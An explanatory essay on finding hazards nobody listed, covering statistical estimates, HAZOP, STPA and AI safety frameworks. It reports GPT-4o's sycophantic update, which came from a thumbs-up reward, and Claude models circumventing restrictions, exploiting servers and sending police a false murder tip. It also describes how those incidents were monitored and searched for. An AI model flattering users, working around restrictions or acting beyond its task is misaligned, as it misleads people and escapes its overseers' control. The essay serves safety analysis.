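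A better estimate of the unseen share would not solve this. In the example, if severe incidents were one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the average cost would fall from $3,000 to about $1,200, but the unseen share would change by less than 0.01 percentage points. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can estimate the unseen share with a small error relative to its size for every distribution. Guaranteeing that accuracy requires assumptions about how common the rare kinds are, and a record that contains none of those kinds can't confirm the assumptions.

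### Whether more testing is still finding new things

Developers can use even a rough estimate to judge whether more testing of the same sort is worthwhile. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. One car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, and the other faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

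After a billion miles, each car has met about 1,000 surprises. The car with 100 kinds of surprise has met each kind about ten times, and its engineers may have fixed them all. The other car has met only about 1% of its kinds. Fixing those would lengthen the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a distribution like the second car's could make it impossible to reach safety by driving, failing and fixing.

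The engineers don't know which situation they are in, but they could find out using Good and Turing's estimate. For the car with 100 kinds of surprise, almost no kind would have been seen only once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind would be close to zero. For the other car, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of kinds seen only once, so the estimate would be 99%. An error of a few percentage points would not change the conclusion.

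Smaller records can give a similar indication. In the example with 1,000 incident reports, the developer could count the kinds that occurred exactly twice. If the unseen kinds each make up about one in 1,000 incidents, there should be about 20 kinds that occurred twice, and further testing will soon find most of the unseen kinds. If the rare kinds each make up one in a million incidents, there should be almost no kinds that occurred twice, and the next 1,000 reports will contain about 40 new kinds without noticeably reducing the number left.

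Kodiak, a developer of self-driving trucks, says its risk assessment counts missing evidence against the system, which gives its engineers a reason to test scenarios they have barely explored. This principle makes sense when the share of hazards that are of a new kind stops falling. Developers will then gain more from deliberately looking for hazards, and from fallbacks that work without recognising the hazard, than from more miles of ordinary driving.

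## Searching for hazards that are on no list

Engineers can start looking for hazards before anyone has built the system. The National Academies list hazard analysis as the first step in a safety assessment. In later steps, engineers estimate how likely and serious each hazard is, then add safeguards and test them. If they miss a hazard in the first step, it gets no safeguard and probably no test, so engineers have developed ways to make that step depend less on what they happen to think of.

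### Guide words and unsafe control actions

The British chemicals company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team goes through a design part by part and combines each quantity, such as flow or temperature, with a fixed set of guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, and other than. When the team combines "reverse" with "flow", they ask what would happen if liquid ran backwards through a pipe, even if nobody has seen that happen.

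For a driverless car, combining the guide word "reverse" with "direction of travel" might have led someone to think of the pickup truck towed backwards in Phoenix. But if a car's design involves 200 quantities, seven guide words produce 1,400 questions. Many accidents happen only when two unusual things occur together, and 1,400 questions make about 980,000 pairs. The team has to choose which pairs to discuss, and it will tend to choose those that resemble accidents it knows about.

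Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every component does what its designers intended. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system's controllers, which may be people or machines, and the commands and feedback that pass between them. Next they ask when each command would be unsafe, and finally what could cause that to happen.

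Take a fleet of driverless taxis that sometimes ask remote staff for permission to cross a junction. The loss is a death or injury, and one hazardous state is a car standing where it blocks an ambulance. The command is "proceed", and STPA considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Problem with the command | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Staff don't give it | The car stays put and blocks the ambulance |
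| Staff give it when they shouldn't | The car drives into the path of another vehicle |
| Staff give it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Traffic builds up behind the waiting car |
| It stays in force too long or ends too soon | The car acts on permission that no longer fits the traffic |

The analysts next ask why permission might come too late. A staff member could be distracted, the connection could be slow, or cars could be sending more requests than staff can answer. Even if nobody has thought of a power cut, the last cause leads to a safety requirement, for instance that a car must be able to clear a junction without permission after a set time.

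This example is easy to write after the San Francisco power cut. Before it, an analyst who had seen staff answer every request within seconds might have written only "connection fails". Analysts using STPA still have to think of the answers to its questions themselves.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the automotive standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

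| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Keep it that way | Change the design or restrict where the car drives |
| **Unknown** | No action needed | Search, so that the scenario becomes known |

The backwards truck was an unknown unsafe scenario until the first crash. The crash made it known to anyone who looked into it, but a second Waymo car hit the same truck minutes later. It became a known safe scenario only when Waymo changed the software. Engineers can count the known scenarios but not the unknown unsafe ones, so the standard asks for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Much of that evidence comes from test driving.

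Some unknown scenarios lie between known ones. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, recommends dividing a system's operational design domain into scenarios and deliberately collecting training data for each, because most machine learning uses data that people gathered for other purposes. Dietterich also proposes a check on what a trained model *f* does between two neighbouring examples, *x₁* and *x₂*. It finds the largest gap between the model's output and a straight line:

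*largest value of |f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − (αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂))|, for α from 0 to 1*

Suppose a model brakes at 80% of full force for an obstacle 20 m away and at 40% for one 30 m away. At 25 m it should brake at about 60%. If it brakes at 10%, the gap is 50 percentage points, and the engineers have found a fault that neither example showed. Dietterich warns that existing ways of computing the gap may not work for large networks. The check also can't test scenarios outside the training examples.

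### How many hazards the methods find

Methods of hazard analysis are hard to test because nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards to check the results against. One solution is to use a design that has already had an accident and choose analysts who don't know about it. The Electric Power Research Institute in the US did this with a nuclear plant. According to Leveson, several teams used different methods, and only the team using STPA found the scenario that had happened. This is the right kind of test, but it involved only one accident, and the account comes from Leveson, who invented STPA.

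Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method for working out how each component could fail, on a collision-avoidance system for cars. Both methods found almost every type of hazard in the study, but FMEA found more component failures and STPA found more software errors. The researchers could count only hazards that at least one method had found.

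The overlap between two hazard analyses gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. If one team finds 30 hazards, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the second team has found 60% of the first team's hazards. If its 24 hazards are also 60% of all hazards, there are 40 in total, and since the teams have found 36 between them, four are missing. This assumes that the teams miss hazards independently. If some hazards are difficult for everyone to imagine, the true number of missing hazards will be higher.

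Early studies of language models have the same limitation. In 2023 Yi Qi, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an emergency braking system and to a system for managing electricity demand. They found it too unreliable on its own, but thought it might outperform human experts if people guided it carefully. Current models are far more capable, but researchers who judge a model against experts still can't credit it for a real hazard that the experts would dismiss, or mark it down for one that the experts also missed. Past accidents would make a better test, but the accident reports may be in the model's training data.

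### Near misses

Once a system is running, its accidents and near misses can reveal hazards without an analyst having to imagine them first. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to approach the airport allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines. NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for such events since 1976.

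Dietterich recommends keeping count of anomalies (unusual inputs or behaviour) and near misses as early signs of unknown kinds of failure. For known hazards, near misses are fairly easy to count. Engineers set a safety margin around each hazardous state, such as a minimum distance to other objects, and fit sensors that record when the system enters that margin.

The harder case is what Dietterich calls a counterfactual near miss. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 m from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming, jumps back, and the car passes 2.4 m away. The car's log shows that it met the requirement, but if the pedestrian had stood still, the gap might have been 0.2 m. To detect such a near miss, software has to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had not reacted. Judea Pearl's theory of causality provides the mathematics for this estimate, but Dietterich says practical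 methods are still needed, whereas anomaly detection methods are already mature.

People also have to treat near misses as warnings. Foam broke off the fuel tank on many space shuttle flights, and because the shuttles returned safely, NASA's managers came to see it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam fatally damaged *Columbia*. In experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people who learned that an earlier risk had turned out well by luck then took more risk than people without that information.

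### What AI safety frameworks do about unnamed risks

Developers of the most advanced AI models have written safety frameworks that name certain severe risks and set thresholds for them. When a model's abilities reach a threshold, the developer is supposed to add safeguards. A car has an operational design domain that engineers can divide into scenarios, but Dietterich points out that a general-purpose model usually has none. How developers treat risks that their frameworks don't name therefore matters more.

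The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, divides risks into "Tracked Categories" and "Research Categories". The tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible for OpenAI to track it. The research categories cover emerging risks that don't yet meet these criteria, such as models that deliberately hide their abilities.

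The other frameworks differ mainly in how a new risk can be added to the list. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Framework | Named risks | Provision for other risks |
|---|---|---|
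| OpenAI (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Research categories, and tracking if a risk meets all five criteria |
| Anthropic (2024–25 versions) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | A list of further abilities to investigate, including cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The same weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | The company expects to revise the list |
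| EU Code of Practice | The same weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Developers must look for other systemic risks of each model |

The EU Code goes furthest because it makes the search a duty. A developer who signs it has to list possible risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, and must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI similarly promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version has a general process for assessing risks, but it requires a danger to be measurable, which is difficult when somebody has only just noticed it.

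Requiring thresholds to be measurable is useful because a threshold that nobody can test would be easy to ignore and would take attention from dangers that are better understood. Anthropic's policy now also includes public risk reports every three to six months, in which the company can discuss problems that were unknown when it last set its thresholds.

Naming a risk doesn't settle how to handle it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework in August 2026 because its Astra model had come close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity, a risk that had been on the list from the start. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules, has sections on outside experts and on changing the framework.

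### Testers and usage records

Before releasing a model, a developer can look for risks that nobody has listed through open-ended red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave in any way they can. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published almost 39,000 such attempts by 324 paid workers. They let the workers choose which harms to look for, then grouped the attempts by content. The harmful answers ranged from offensive language to subtler advice on unethical but non-violent behaviour.

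The other approach is to search records of actual use. In 2024 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system in which language models summarise conversations, group similar ones and describe each group without showing staff the originals. One purpose was to find uses that nobody had thought to look for. Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, even though each conversation looked harmless by itself.

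Testing before release and searching records of use find different hazards. Suppose a model behaves badly in one ordinary conversation in 100,000. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations resembling ordinary use have a 1% chance of seeing the problem, while a service with 10 million conversations a day will produce about 100 cases on the first day. For an even chance of finding the problem in their 1,000 conversations, testers would have to provoke it about 70 times as often as ordinary users do. Good testers may well manage that for a danger they suspect. The records are much more likely to reveal a danger they don't suspect, but only after the model has already affected people.

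A developer needs both the records and a measure that separates harmful conversations from good ones. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on a measure that favoured the harmful behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

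The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI was sure something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. STPA is meant for this kind of failure, in which parts that work separately fail in combination.

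Sycophancy was a known risk before the GPT-4o update. Researchers had published measurements of it in language models since 2022, OpenAI's staff had discussed it in relation to GPT-4o, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. But none of the tests an update had to pass before launch measured it. OpenAI's safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and its other tests of behaviour "generally looked good". In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect when a model flatters its users.

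The best warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had no specific test to run. They said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because its measurements were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added tests for sycophancy to the launch process and committed to blocking a launch on the basis of testers' impressions, even when the measurements are good.

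Sycophancy was an older problem, but a new use of ChatGPT had made it more hazardous. OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. Sycophancy does little damage when someone shares a poem, but it is dangerous when someone asks whether to stop taking their medication.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

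On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unrequested actions on real websites. It sorted these into four categories: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting round a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. It described the real-world effects as minimal.

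On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators.

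Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. This list of forbidden actions didn't rule out submitting forms, so it failed in the same way as a content filter whose training data lacks a category.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

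Anthropic spent months searching its records. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The scan missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage picked out the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious.

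A search of records also depends on someone deciding what to look for. A search for break-ins will miss a false police tip, however many transcripts it covers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic looked first for incidents as severe as the break-ins, and only then for milder cases in which a model had affected real websites. That order is sensible, but each search still covered only the kind of incident chosen for it.

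Anthropic had identified part of this risk beforehand. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's earlier safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists "restriction circumvention", which occurred in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs, among the behaviours the company already monitored. Anthropic says that in most of the October cases, Claude similarly worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. The false tip fits this category less well, because no instruction blocked the model. The general danger of an AI agent acting on real websites was well known, but the published accounts don't show that anyone had listed false police reports as a hazard.

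The company has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is confident in its new monitoring. It says the new tools blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging for those four categories, but these were known cases, and the tools might miss an action of a fifth kind.

### What the law expects developers to foresee

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks. The phrase comes from a much older idea in negligence law, that people should be held responsible for harm they could have anticipated with reasonable care. Courts have had to decide how closely the harm must match what someone could have anticipated, and two British cases from the 1960s show how this can affect the outcome.

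In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid. The cover reacted in a way that nobody knew was possible at the time, and the liquid erupted over another worker. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable. A splash had been foreseeable, but the judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

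Whether an AI risk counts as foreseeable depends just as much on how broadly it is described. Few people would have predicted that a model would invent a murder witness in Philadelphia, but it was easy to predict that a model told to carry out tasks on random web pages would eventually submit a form it shouldn't. Describing risks broadly makes more of them foreseeable, which is good for safety but can weaken a developer's defense in court.

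California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on both foresight and reports of what has gone wrong. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. These include helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escaping the developer's control.

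Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law lists the incidents that count:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- death or injury because someone stole or tampered with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work)
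- death or injury because people lost control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The false tip appears to match none of these, and the GPT-4o update would not have matched any either if the law had existed in 2025. The 15-day deadline also runs from discovery, so the law sets no limit on how long a developer may take to notice an incident. An aviation-style scheme would also collect minor events, even harmless ones, because a harmless event is sometimes the first example of a new kind of hazard. It would also produce many more reports to review.

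### Possibilities nobody has conceived

Better searches find more of the missing hazards, but there is an argument that no search can find them all. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford examined cases in which scientists chose the best theory they knew when nobody had thought of a better one that fitted the same evidence. Darwin, for example, thought that the parts of a parent's body sent out particles that formed the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parent and child might instead resemble each other because both had developed from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that, since this has happened repeatedly, today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too.

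The problem carries over to probability. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after some evidence *E*:

*P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)*

Calculating *P(E)* means adding up how well every possible explanation predicts the evidence. An analyst can add an explanation called "something else" and give it a probability, but can't say how strongly it predicts a particular sensor reading. If the analyst leaves it out, the known explanations will share 100% of the probability, even when all of them are wrong.

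In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for adjusting probabilities when someone discovers a new possibility. The probabilities of the old possibilities all shrink by the same proportion, so their ratios stay the same. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that a fever is caused by a bacterial infection, 30% by flu and 10% by a drug reaction. The doctor then learns of a new virus and gives it a 20% chance. The other figures shrink to 48%, 24% and 8%, and a bacterial infection is still twice as likely as flu.

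The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new virus should get, which is 20% here. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have also argued that the ratios between the old probabilities shouldn't always stay the same. If the new virus causes much the same symptoms as flu, it is mainly an alternative to flu as an explanation, so the doctor has reason to take most of the 20% from flu.

In later work, Karni and Vierø allowed for people who know they may be unaware of something. Such a person can reserve some probability for surprises, much as the Good-Turing estimate gives a single probability for all unseen kinds of event. This partly answers the objection, because a possibility that nobody has described can still count towards a total. But an engineer can't use a total of 4% to decide which sensor to fit.

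Some protections work without a description of the hazard. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1988 that societies often do better to build up resources for recovering from surprises than to try to predict them. David Woods, who studies how complex systems fail, describes a resilient system as one that is "poised to adapt". Dietterich suggests that engineers achieve this by keeping the design process, including its tools and rejected options, ready to restart after release so that they can quickly try a different design.

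Dietterich cites Jean Carlson and John Doyle's theory of highly optimised tolerance, which holds that systems tuned to perform well against known hazards tend to become fragile towards others. A company that trims every margin it has no record of needing saves money as long as nothing new happens, so a spare margin looks like waste until a new hazard appears. It is also hard to work out how much margin to keep without some idea of what it is for.

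OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is a small example of resilience. The company needed a previous version that worked and users who noticed the problem within days, but it didn't need to understand the fault. Restoring the old model couldn't undo what people had done on advice from the new one.
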